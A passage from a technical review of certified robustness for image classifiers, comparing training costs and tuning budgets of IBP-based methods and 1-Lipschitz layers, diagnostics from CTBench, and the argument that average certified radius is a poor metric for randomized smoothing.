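| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) | IBP on the first part of the network, then an attack per class on the rest |
| STAPS | TAPS cost + (M + 1)T | TAPS and an attack on the input |

M is the total number of attack steps (including restarts), K is the number of classes, and t is the share of T that falls in the first part of the network.

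For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBench's default attack takes 8 steps from each of 3 starting points, so M = 24. A SABR batch then takes (24 + 2)T = 26T, 13 times IBP's 2T. TAPS needs far more computation because it attacks each of the ten classes separately. If the first part of the network accounts for half the computation in an ordinary step, a TAPS batch takes 2 × 0.5T + 10 × 25 × 0.5T = 126T, 63 times as much as IBP.

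### What the runs took

The measured differences are much smaller. These are the training times at 2/255, all on the same type of graphics processor:

| Method | Cost relative to IBP, by count | Training time (s) | Time relative to IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1 | 12,000 | 1 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2 | 27,000 | 2.3 |
| PGD | 12.5 | 28,000 | 2.3 |
| SABR | 13 | 24,000 | 2.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 13 | 36,000 | 3.0 |
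| TAPS | 63, if t = T/2 | 110,000 | 9.2 |

If IBP's 12,000 seconds correspond to 2T per batch, SABR's 24,000 seconds correspond to 4T, which is enough for 2 attack steps rather than 24. SABR and MTL-IBP also have the same operation count, but MTL-IBP took 50% longer than SABR.

Operation counts predict training time better when the attack is short. At a radius of 8/255, MTL-IBP uses a single attack step from 3 starting points, so it should take 2.5 times as long to train as IBP, and it took 2.0 times as long. SABR uses 10 steps from 3 starting points at that radius, so it should take 16 times as long as IBP, but it took 3.7 times as long.

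Several things could explain the gap:

- An attack step needs gradients only for the image and not for the weights, which saves roughly a third of an ordinary step. This alone would lower SABR's predicted ratio at 2/255 from 13 to 9.
- A graphics processor may handle the three starting points side by side in little more time than one. If the extra two were free, the ratio would be 5.
- Every method spends time loading images and updating weights, and this shared time pulls the ratios towards 1.
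- The final runs may have used fewer attack steps than the default.

The published times are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. A fifth possibility, that IBP itself takes much more than 2T, looks less likely. When Shi and colleagues timed the same seven-layer design on CIFAR-10, an ordinary epoch took 30.0 seconds and an IBP epoch took 54.8, a ratio of 1.8. A CROWN-IBP epoch took 78.5 seconds, which is 2.6 times as long as an ordinary one, compared with 4 times by operation count.

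A 13-fold increase in computation might rule out SABR for a small research group, but a doubling of training time from 3.3 to 6.7 hours probably would not, because SABR's certified accuracy is more than seven points higher than IBP's.

### A contribution that shows mainly in training time

Operation counts per batch also leave out the number of batches. Early IBP training needed little computation per step but a very long schedule, which Shi and colleagues made much shorter.

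The long schedule was a response to exploding bounds. With a standard choice of random starting weights (Xavier initialisation), each layer widens the average interval by a factor of about √n/4, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. For n = 576 the factor is 6, so six layers widen the interval by a factor of about 47,000, which makes the loss useless for training at the full radius. Researchers therefore started at a radius of 0 and raised it slowly, over hundreds of epochs in the original method.

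Shi and colleagues instead chose the scale of the starting weights so that the factor is 1 for every n. They also normalised the values before every ReLU. During the early epochs, they added a penalty that keeps the bounds tight and stops too many neurons from switching off. With these changes, 160 epochs were enough on CIFAR-10, and the radius increased during about 80 of them.

In a comparison at 8/255 with the same 160 epochs, the new starting weights and penalty raised average certified accuracy from 32.99% to 34.42% and lengthened training by 9%, from 8,748 to 9,512 seconds. This comparison leaves out the method's main benefit, which is a shorter schedule. Every 100 epochs of IBP took about an hour and a half on the hardware used. Nearly all later work on IBP-based training has adopted the method, but a table of certified accuracy cannot show the time it saves.

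A longer schedule can work better than the shortest workable one. Kaulen and colleagues searched over schedules that raised the radius for up to three-quarters of training, and found that IBP gave better trade-offs with longer ramps than recent work had used. Their three listed IBP networks for 8/255 had ramps of 129 to 163 epochs, out of 260.

### Equal hours for seven kinds of layer

Another approach is to give every method the same training time and compare their accuracy. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) did this in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* for a different family of provably robust networks, those built from 1-Lipschitz layers. A 1-Lipschitz layer never increases the distance between two inputs. A network made only of such layers has the same property, which limits how much a small change to an image can alter the class scores.

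Certification then takes only one ordinary pass through the network, to check whether the correct class's score exceeds every other class's by more than √2 × ε. If it does, no change to the input of length ε can overturn the prediction. Nearly all the computation therefore happens during training.

Here ε is the straight-line (Euclidean) length of the whole change, not a limit on each pixel value. Prach and colleagues use ε = 36/255, so the required lead is about 0.2. This radius allows one pixel value to move by 36 steps, but not all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to move by 2 steps at once, a change of length about 111/255. Their certified accuracies are therefore not comparable with those for IBP-based methods.

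They compared seven ways of building 1-Lipschitz convolutions:

- BCOP, Cayley, LOT and SOC make the convolution orthogonal, or nearly so, meaning that it preserves distances. Cayley and LOT do this with Fourier transforms, and SOC by applying several convolutions in a row.
- AOL, CPL and SLL only keep distances from growing, which they do by rescaling with an upper bound on how much the layer can stretch its input.

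All seven used the same overall architecture, loss and optimiser, in four sizes from about 1.5 to 100 million parameters and on four datasets. Prach and colleagues measured the time per epoch on an A100 GPU, calculated how many epochs fit into 2, 10 and 24 hours, and trained for that many epochs. They also measured peak memory during training, and speed and memory use when classifying images.

*“1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024) explains in its technical appendix why it uses hours rather than epochs. All seven layers can represent similar functions and could reach comparable accuracy if trained to convergence. In practice, training never converges because the loss falls only with the logarithm of the number of epochs, so what matters is how far a method gets in the time available.

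For each budget, the next table gives the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of the best of the four sizes. The second column shows how many epochs a 25-million-parameter network completes in 2 hours.

| Layer | Epochs in 2 hours | Certified, 2 hours (%) | Certified, 10 hours (%) | Certified, 24 hours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 522 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| SOC | 201 | 60.3 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| SLL | 353 | 59.8 | 61.5 | 62.8 |
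| LOT | 11 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| Cayley | 70 | 58.1 | 60.2 | 61.1 |
| AOL | 367 | 57.9 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| BCOP | 94 | 57.9 | 59.9 | 61.5 |

CPL is the best choice with 2 hours of training, and SOC is the best with 10 or more. LOT overtakes SLL between 2 and 10 hours. The ranking changes more on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. BCOP's best network there had 15.6% certified accuracy after 2 hours, the lowest of the seven methods, and 80.1% after 24 hours, second to CPL. Small differences deserve little weight, since one AOL network was 0.2 points worse after 24 hours than after 10.

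The best network size also depends on the budget. The largest SLL network had 38.9% certified accuracy after 2 hours and 62.3% after 24. LOT did best with its smallest network at 2 and 10 hours because larger ones completed so few epochs. Its largest network did not fit into 80 GB of memory.

However, slow layers were not generally worse. SOC and LOT are both slow but finished first and third at 24 hours. Prach and colleagues think a layer's ability to pass a signal through almost unchanged matters more than the number of epochs.

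As with CTBench, operation counts predicted training time poorly. SOC applies five convolutions per layer during training but took only about three times as long as a standard convolution, and CPL applies two but was only slightly slower than the standard one. Prach and colleagues cite parallel processing and overheads such as parameter updates as reasons.

Taking all the measures together, they recommend CPL, especially for larger images. They suggest SOC for users with ample computing power and time, and AOL or BCOP where classification speed is crucial, because after training these two need no more computation than a standard convolution. These recommendations may now be out of date, though the argument for comparing methods on equal budgets probably is not. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) lists newer designs, including block reflector layers from 2025 and LipNeXt from 2026, which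 scales to billions of parameters.

### Tuning costs more than the final run

The 24-hour budget does not include the search for a learning rate and weight decay. For most combinations of layer, size and dataset, Prach and colleagues first trained 16 networks for 2 hours each, with random values for both settings, and kept the values that gave the highest certified accuracy on validation images. This search used 32 hours of training, compared with at most 24 for the final run. They reused the same settings for the longer budgets, which could put a layer at a disadvantage if its best settings change with training length.

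Tuning takes an even larger share in IBP-based training. If each took as long as the final MTL-IBP run at 2/255, CTBench's maximum of 250 evaluations per method would need 2,500 hours. The 300-trial searches by Kaulen and colleagues took these times:

| Setting | IBP (hours) | CROWN-IBP (hours) | SABR (hours) | MTL-IBP (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 96 | 318 | 227 | 237 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 159 | 457 | 297 | 340 |
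| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 758 | 1,568 | 1,495 | 1,577 |

CROWN-IBP used the most compute of any method on CIFAR-10, probably because it ran without loss fusion there. Tuning it took more than three times as much compute as tuning IBP and produced a large improvement over earlier results at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues limited the compute for the SABR and MTL-IBP searches by starting each attack from one point instead of CTBench's three.

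### Equal trials or equal hours

If every method gets the same number of trials to find good settings, the comparison does not depend on how fast the code or hardware is. But methods that need more computation per trial get more in total. At 2/255, IBP could have run about 740 trials in the 237 hours that MTL-IBP used. Equal trials may also favour methods with fewer settings to tune, and in this search IBP has 12 while MTL-IBP has 14.

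Comparing methods at equal training hours is closer to the situation of a user with a fixed computing budget. But an inefficient implementation then makes the method itself look worse, and the result may not hold on another graphics processor.

Giving IBP and MTL-IBP equal hours would not have changed their order by hypervolume in Kaulen and colleagues' search on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, MTL-IBP could have run about 120 trials in the 96 hours IBP took, or 40 for each of the three random seeds. It needed only 10 per seed to reach a hypervolume of 0.448, above IBP's final 0.399. At 8/255, IBP finished ahead by 0.213 to 0.203 even though its search took less than half as long, so equal hours could only have widened its lead.

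Equal hours matter more when the budget is small or the methods are close, as with CPL and SOC. Since neither rule suits every purpose, the most useful report gives the number of trials, the hours and the hardware, so that readers can estimate what a method would achieve on their own budget.

### Cost and stability in one table

Research on fast adversarial training already has a benchmark of this kind. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty variants of adversarial training with the same network design and 100 epochs each. They report training time, peak memory and the spread over three runs beside clean and adversarial accuracy. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, at the mean and standard deviation of three runs:

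| Method | Clean (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Time (s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54 ± 2.06 | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 1,824 | 1.95 |
| LIET | 80.68 ± 0.51 | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 1.40 |
| NuAT | 80.98 ± 0.91 | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 1.90 |
| ELLE | 77.78 ± 8.82 | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 2,943 | 2.50 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 ± 0.32 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 1.39 |

Multi-step PGD has the highest adversarial accuracy, but NuAT, a single-step method, comes within 0.39 points of it in 42% of the training time, and LIET comes within 0.50 points in 37%.

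The spread across runs reveals failures that could go unnoticed in a single run. ELLE's figures are consistent with two runs at about 47% adversarial accuracy and one at about 3%, so reporting only the best of the three would make the method look sound. NuAT is stable on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its adversarial accuracy averages 14.41% with a standard deviation of 3.29, while LIET reaches 26.64% with a deviation of 0.13.

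Pan and Yao avoid most tuning by using the same general training settings for every method. This isolates the effect of the training algorithm, but it may penalise methods that need a different learning rate or schedule. CTBench and the 2026 Pareto-front study spent many hours trying to remove this problem.

CTBench's appendix contains enough data for a similar table on certified training. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the training times belong to the main runs and the accuracies are means and standard deviations over three seeds:

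| Method | Training (hours) | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 3.3 | 66.85 ± 0.72 | 55.32 ± 0.68 |
| SABR | 6.7 | 77.82 ± 0.28 | 63.62 ± 0.22 |
| CROWN-IBP | 7.5 | 67.56 ± 0.04 | 56.69 ± 0.58 |
| MTL-IBP | 10.0 | 78.91 ± 0.16 | 64.00 ± 0.37 |
| STAPS | 12.5 | 76.88 ± 0.15 | 63.96 ± 0.27 |
| TAPS | 30.6 | 74.76 ± 0.34 | 61.37 ± 0.09 |

SABR has higher average clean and certified accuracy than CROWN-IBP and TAPS here, and it takes less time to train. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, but its lead over SABR is 0.38 points, about the size of its own standard deviation, and it takes about 50% longer to train. Its 1.09-point lead over SABR in clean accuracy is a better reason to accept the longer training time.

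## Inside the CTBench models: which properties track certified accuracy

After ranking the methods in CTBench, Mao and colleagues examined the trained networks to see what the better ones have in common. They found that the number of unstable neurons rises with certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They also measured propagation tightness, model utilisation, errors shared across networks, and accuracy on corrupted images. Only tightness follows certified accuracy closely, and only at small radii. None of these properties could replace certified accuracy for ranking methods, but the shared errors change how average certified accuracy should be interpreted.

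### Propagation tightness

Propagation tightness measures how close IBP's bounds are to the best possible ones. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, define it for each output as a ratio:

tightness = width of the smallest interval containing every possible output / width of IBP's interval

A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a tightness near 0 means that its interval is many times too wide. Take a small network without ReLUs, whose inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie in [−1, 1]:

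h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = h₁ + h₂

- IBP computes [−2, 2] for h₁ and for h₂, and so [−4, 4] for y, which is 8 wide.
- In fact x₂ cancels, leaving y = 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2] and is 4 wide.
- The tightness is 4/8 = 0.5.

If h₂ were x₁ + x₂ instead, y would be 2x₁ + 2x₂. Its true range is [−4, 4], so the tightness would be 1, but x₂ would no longer cancel out. In a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact only if every route from a given input to a given output has the same sign. With ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, training could set only 19 of the 100 signs that link inputs to outputs, and those would fix the rest. Mao, Müller and colleagues therefore take high tightness to indicate strong regularisation, meaning that the weights are so constrained that the network fits the data less well.

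Exact output ranges take too much computation for large ReLU networks, so a local approximation is used instead. It runs the unmodified image through the network, removes every neuron that is off, and lets every neuron that is on pass its input straight through. This leaves a linear network, whose two widths are easy to compute. On a small MNIST network trained at a radius of 0.05, the result was within about 0.5% of the exact value up to that radius and within 2.2% at 0.1. It may be less accurate at 0.3, where more neurons can switch on or off.

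Before training, tightness is very low. It is about 0.056 for a random two-layer linear network with 500 inner neurons, and it falls exponentially as layers are added. Rescaling the starting weights, as Shi and colleagues do to stop the bounds from exploding, cannot change tightness because it multiplies both widths by the same factor. IBP training can raise tightness to 0.98.

### Lower tightness and higher certified accuracy

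At the small radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found a perfect negative relation between tightness and certified accuracy among the six certified training methods, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At the larger radii, 0.3 and 8/255, tightness was generally much higher and the relation was unclear.

At 2/255, the methods rank in the same order by certified accuracy when averaged over three seeds, so the result does not depend on a lucky run. On MNIST at 0.1, the best and worst networks differ by only 31 of 10,000 images, and SABR and STAPS swap places in the averages, so the perfect order there is partly luck.

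The unclear relation at 8/255 may also be weak evidence about tightness. All the methods except CROWN-IBP are practically tied in certified accuracy there, so no property could be expected to predict their order.

An earlier experiment by Mao, Müller and colleagues covers a wider range of methods, all on CIFAR-10 with the same four-layer network. It includes COLT, which uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R, which uses them only as a weak penalty. The certified accuracies for these two come from their original papers.

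| Method | Tightness, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 (%) | Tightness, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | – | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

At 2/255, certified accuracy rises as tightness falls from 0.803 to 0.033, then drops slightly for COLT. PGD has the lowest tightness, so ranking all methods by low tightness would put it first, even though the verifier in CTBench could prove almost nothing about PGD networks. At 8/255 the relation is reversed, and the two tightest networks are more than three points ahead of COLT and IBP-R in certified accuracy. The perfect relation in CTBench therefore depends on comparing only methods that train on interval bounds.

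Tightness has no ideal value to aim for either. When Mao, Müller and colleagues lowered SABR's trade-off parameter λ at radius 2/255, clean and certified accuracy both improved until tightness fell below 0.5. But the best CTBench networks at the same radius have a tightness near 0.

They found that SABR's tightness depends mainly on the size of the box passed through the network in training, and much less on the perturbation radius. CTBench's SABR network for 2/255 was trained with boxes of half-width 0.3/255, while the one for 8/255 was trained with boxes of half-width 5.6/255, about 19 times as wide. Tightness thus results largely from how much weight the training puts on interval bounds, which researchers already control through the trade-off parameter.

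### Model utilisation

Model utilisation is the share of neurons active on the unmodified input. IBP training tends to lower it, because a neuron that stays off for every permitted image outputs 0 and adds no width to the bounds. Shi and colleagues warned that too many inactive neurons would limit what a network can learn and block the gradients needed for training.

CTBench's MNIST networks at 0.1 do not fit this expectation. TAPS and MTL-IBP switch off more neurons than IBP, yet have higher clean accuracy (99.16% and 99.18%, against 98.87%) and higher certified accuracy (98.52% and 98.37%, against 98.26%).

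This is weaker evidence against the warning than it seems, because the two groups count different things. Shi and colleagues call a neuron inactive if its IBP bounds show it is off for every permitted change to an image. Mao and colleagues count neurons that are off on the unmodified image, and some of those may switch on when the image changes slightly. Also, a neuron that is off for one image may be essential for others. If each neuron responded to just one of the ten digits, utilisation would be about 10%, even though every neuron would be in use.

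The pattern changes at the larger MNIST radius, 0.3, where TAPS and MTL-IBP keep more neurons active than at 0.1 but IBP does not. Mao and colleagues suggest that this ability to adapt could be crucial, and that IBP has trouble keeping its clean accuracy high without it. Their results give this little support. At 0.3, IBP's clean accuracy is 98.54% and TAPS's is 98.56%, a difference of two images, while MTL-IBP classifies 20 more images correctly than IBP. They also note that EDAC, the stronger of their two adversarial training methods, adapts in the same way and is more accurate than PGD under attack. EDAC does have the higher accuracy under attack at 0.3, but PGD is ahead by two images at 0.1.

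On CIFAR-10, none of the certified training methods keeps more neurons active at 8/255 than at 2/255, though both adversarial training methods do. Even in networks from standard training, most neurons are inactive for a given image, with 43% active on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that utilisation follows no consistent pattern across datasets. Utilisation is not a sound basis for ranking methods, because a higher value goes with better results in one setting and worse results in another.

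### Shared errors

To test whether networks fail on the same images, Mao and colleagues counted, for each test image, how many of the six certified training methods produced a network that was provably robust on that image. They compared these counts with those expected if the networks failed independently.

Under independence, the chance that all six networks have a proof for an image is the product of their certified accuracies. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the accuracies in CTBench's main results give:

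0.5599 × 0.5711 × 0.6361 × 0.6127 × 0.6421 × 0.6441 ≈ 0.0515

That is 515 of the 10,000 images. Multiplying the six failure rates in the same way gives 34 images without any proof. CTBench lists 507 and 35, which suggests slightly different verification results. The observed numbers are far higher:

| Setting | Certified for none | Expected | Certified for one to five | Certified for all six | Expected |
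|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 164 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 368 | 9,180 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 3,339 | 4,311 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,526 | 2,268 | 18 |

Certified accuracy is therefore an average over images of very different difficulty. At 2/255, all six methods certify the same easy images, about 43% of the test set, and all six fail on another 23.5%. They differ only on the remaining 3,339 images. MTL-IBP certifies roughly 64% of these and IBP roughly 39%, so a lead of 8.42 points on the whole test set is a lead of about 25 points on these images. On MNIST at 0.1, the methods differ on only 164 images.

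Mao and colleagues suggest that each input may have an intrinsic difficulty. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* offers one possible reason.

This 2024 paper argues that the Bayes error, the error that even the best possible classifier makes because the classes overlap, limits how high certified accuracy can go.

However, overlapping classes cannot explain most of the shared failures at 2/255. CTBench's PGD network misclassifies only 1,133 unmodified images, so it must classify at least 1,217 of the 2,350 shared failures correctly. The difficulty with these images is being robust or proving robustness, not recognising the object. MTL-IBP, the best network, has no proof for 3,559 images, but at least one of the other five networks has a proof for 1,209 of them, so some of its failures are avoidable.

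The networks might also fail on the same images because all six share an architecture and random seed and were trained on interval bounds. To test the effect of architecture, Mao and colleagues also trained the smaller CNN5 on MNIST at 0.3. With IBP training, CNN7 was not certified on 620 images and CNN5 was not certified on 771. They shared 526 of these failures, compared with the 48 expected if the failures were independent. The architecture therefore matters little, but every network in the comparison used interval bounds. A network of 1-Lipschitz layers, for example, might fail on different images.

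### Accuracy on corrupted images

A certificate covers every small change within the radius, while a camera or the weather usually causes larger changes that nobody chose to fool the network. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced tests for such changes, including blur, noise and fog. Mao and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-C, and a similar set for handwritten digits, which Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, built from 15 corruptions. For each corruption, they computed:

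corruption ratio = accuracy on corrupted images / accuracy on unmodified images

Mu and Gilmer's own results show how much the ratio can vary. They compared a network from standard training with a different network that had trained against PGD attacks:

| Images | Standard, accuracy (%) | Standard, ratio | PGD, accuracy (%) | PGD, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 99.22 | 1 | 98.40 | 1 |
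| Brightness | 97.32 | 0.98 | 44.64 | 0.45 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 0.92 | 65.21 | 0.66 |
| Stripe | 91.47 | 0.92 | 62.54 | 0.64 |
| Canny edges | 67.17 | 0.68 | 79.76 | 0.81 |

The PGD network did better on only one of the 15 corruptions, Canny edges, which replaces the digit with its outline. Mu and Gilmer cite earlier work showing that a robust MNIST network treats each pixel as black or white depending on whether its value is above about 0.5. This protects against small changes because the original values are close to 0 or 1. It would also explain the failure on brightness, since brightening can raise a black background above the threshold.

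CTBench's certified networks also fail on brightness and do well on Canny edges. Adversarial training does better than certified training on the stripe corruption. Across MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C, Mao and colleagues report gains over standard training on local changes such as blur, noise and pixelation, and losses on changes to the whole image, such as brightness and contrast. They explain that certified and adversarial training both improve robustness close to the original image, whereas a global change moves far from it.

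CTBench summarises its MNIST-C results in two ways. One summary describes an improvement on every corruption except brightness, and the other says that certified training either helps a lot or does significant harm, depending on the corruption. Mu and Gilmer's less favourable results for adversarial training are a further reason to prefer the second, more cautious summary.

The ratio can also make an inaccurate network look good. A network that assigns every image to the same class has a ratio of 1 if the classes are equally common. This hardly matters on MNIST, where all the networks have similar clean accuracy, but it does on CIFAR-10. CTBench's IBP network for 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 48.51%, compared with 91.27% for standard training. Even if corruption did not affect the IBP network, the standard network would classify more corrupted images correctly as long as its ratio stayed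 above 0.53. Choosing a network for use in poor conditions therefore requires the accuracy on corrupted images as well as the ratio.

An average over corruptions depends on which corruptions the test includes. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that robustness to some corruptions is correlated, so a test with several similar ones in effect counts the same ability more than once. A test with many kinds of blur would favour certified training, and one with many lighting changes would disadvantage it.

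Mao and colleagues found no strong link between a method's rank in certified accuracy and its rank on corrupted images. Accuracy on corrupted images therefore adds information to certified accuracy. A user who expects a particular corruption could use it to rank methods, but the order might change for a different corruption.

### Diagnostics and goals

All these findings are correlations over a few networks, with one network per method in each setting, and a single network can be misleading. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in random seed, and tried to certify 100 images for each at a radius of 0.007. The share certified had a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points, although clean accuracy varied by only 0.057. Those networks had standard training. Certified training is far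 more stable, with standard deviations of at most 0.68 points in CTBench. But Mao and colleagues repeated their runs only to check the accuracies, so we don't know how much tightness or utilisation varies between seeds.

Tuning could change the correlations too. After retuning, Kaulen and colleagues later raised CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 by almost four points, and SABR matched MTL-IBP. If lower tightness accompanies better results at this radius, the retuned CROWN-IBP networks should be less tight than CTBench's.

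Mao and colleagues argue for measuring these properties because they suggest where training could improve, and do not propose them as new scores. Shared errors might justify curriculum learning, in which a network trains on easy examples before hard ones. Low utilisation at large radii suggests improving the early phase of training, because neurons that switch off then are hard to reactivate. The tightness results suggest weakening the regularisation, with more care at large radii. Mao and colleagues did not test these proposals.

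Tightness has already led to one successful prediction. Mao, Müller and colleagues predicted from their theory that IBP-based training should benefit from wider networks but not deeper ones. When they doubled the width of CNN7 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR and from 60.87% to 62.03% with IBP-R. Width also helped in most other settings, but with IBP at 8/255 certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98%.

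## Average certified radius: a summary number that rewards easy inputs

For the methods compared so far, researchers usually fix one radius and count the images that a verifier can certify at it. Randomized smoothing, the probabilistic method on Li and colleagues' leaderboard, gives each image its own certified radius. From 2020, many researchers summarised these radii by reporting their mean, the average certified radius (ACR). Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should abandon ACR, because a method can raise it by improving on easy images while getting worse on hard ones. Their argument against ranking methods by ACR is strong, but the networks they trained to exploit ACR's weakness also do very well on one of the measures they propose instead.

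### From votes to a radius

In randomized smoothing, an ordinary network, the base classifier, votes on many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. Suppose the base classifier gives that answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to the image shorter than R can then alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

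R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

As with 1-Lipschitz networks, R limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.977, the radius is 1.0, which allows a change of 255 steps in one pixel or 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels.

In the proof, the least robust base classifier consistent with p has a flat boundary between the two classes. Moving the image a distance d straight towards that boundary lowers the probability of the winning class from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This probability stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

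Nobody can compute the true probability exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 new copies to count how often the network predicts that class. They calculate a lower confidence bound from the count and use it as p. This bound exceeds the true probability at most 0.1% of the time. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Certification took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

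The number of copies limits the certified radius. If the classifier gives all n copies the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted failure probability. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8, so no image can have a certified radius above about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is.

### One number for all radii

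Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, introduced ACR because two methods are hard to compare if each has the higher certified accuracy at some radii. They define it as:

ACR = sum of the certified radii of all test images / number of test images

A misclassified image counts as having a radius of zero. Suppose four images have radii of 0 (misclassified), 0.4, 0.8 and 2.0. Their ACR is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8. Certified accuracy is 75% up to a radius of 0.4, 50% from there to 0.8, and 25% from there to 2.0. The area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.8, the same as ACR.

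Certified accuracy at a single radius uses much less of this information. At a radius of 0.5, the images with radii of 0.8 and 2.0 count equally, and the one with 0.4 doesn't count. ACR includes the full certified radius of every image, and it can be used to rank any two networks.

Zhai and colleagues' results show why that was convenient. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, their method, MACER, certified 59% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for SmoothAdv, an earlier method that uses adversarial training. At a radius of 0.75, SmoothAdv led 47% to 43%, but MACER had the higher ACR, 0.556 to 0.538.

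### A constant classifier with a growing score

The first objection is that a classifier can get a positive ACR by giving every image the same answer. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it is right on a tenth of the images. Noise never changes its answer, so with 100,000 noisy copies of each image, every correctly classified image has the maximum radius of about 3.8σ, and ACR is 0.1 × 3.8σ = 0.38σ.

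More copies raise the maximum, and Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier can reach any ACR with enough of them. But the growth is very slow. Raising ACR from 0.38σ to 0.5σ takes about 24 million copies per image, or about an hour per image at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10. The proof exposes a flaw in the definition of ACR, but the constant classifier still scores poorly on CIFAR-10 with the standard 100,000 copies. At σ = 0.5, its ACR is 0.19, while the simplest training method in Sun and colleagues' comparison reaches 0.562.

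With two classes the problem appears at ordinary sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier, which is right on half the images, with one that is right on every image and has a true p of 0.9 throughout. At σ = 1, their ACRs are:

| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | p = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

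The ranking changes twice although the classifiers stay the same, and above 200 copies the constant classifier is always ahead. With 100,000 copies, it scores about 1.9 against 1.27.

Sample sizes vary in practice because certification is slow. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a faster method, estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images in the standard way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Using 10,000 copies instead of 100,000 lowers the maximum radius from 3.8σ to 3.2σ, so ACRs from the two procedures are not comparable.

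### Why easy images count for more

The formula itself also favours easy images, those with a high p. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is about 2.5 at p = 0.5, 38 at p = 0.99 and 2,500 at p = 0.9999. Raising an image's p from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing to ACR. With 100,000 copies, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the image's radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Sun and colleagues calculate that this adds as much to ACR as raising another image's p from 0 to 0.76, which would turn a wrong answer into a right one.

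Sun and colleagues acknowledge that easy images aren't necessarily easier to improve. Raising the fraction of an image's noisy copies that are classified correctly from 0.99 to 0.999 means removing nine-tenths of the remaining errors. But a researcher who wants a higher ACR has no reason to work on an image for which that fraction will stay below one half.

ACR strongly influenced which methods counted as the best. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the base classifier and claimed state-of-the-art results. Eight of those ten reported ACR, and seven of the eight made their claim without having the highest certified accuracy at every radius.

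### Training on easy images

To see whether a focus on easy images could reproduce several years of progress in ACR, Sun and colleagues started from Gaussian training, which simply trains the base classifier on noisy images. They made three changes:

1. Partway through training, discard every image whose p is below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. On CIFAR-10, this left 91% of the training images at σ = 0.25, 80% at 0.5 and 58% at 1.0.
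2. Every ten epochs, estimate each remaining image's radius from 16 noisy copies, and train more often on images with large radii.
3. When the network classifies a noisy copy correctly, use an attack to look for different noise of the same length that makes it fail. This produces useful training examples even for very easy images.

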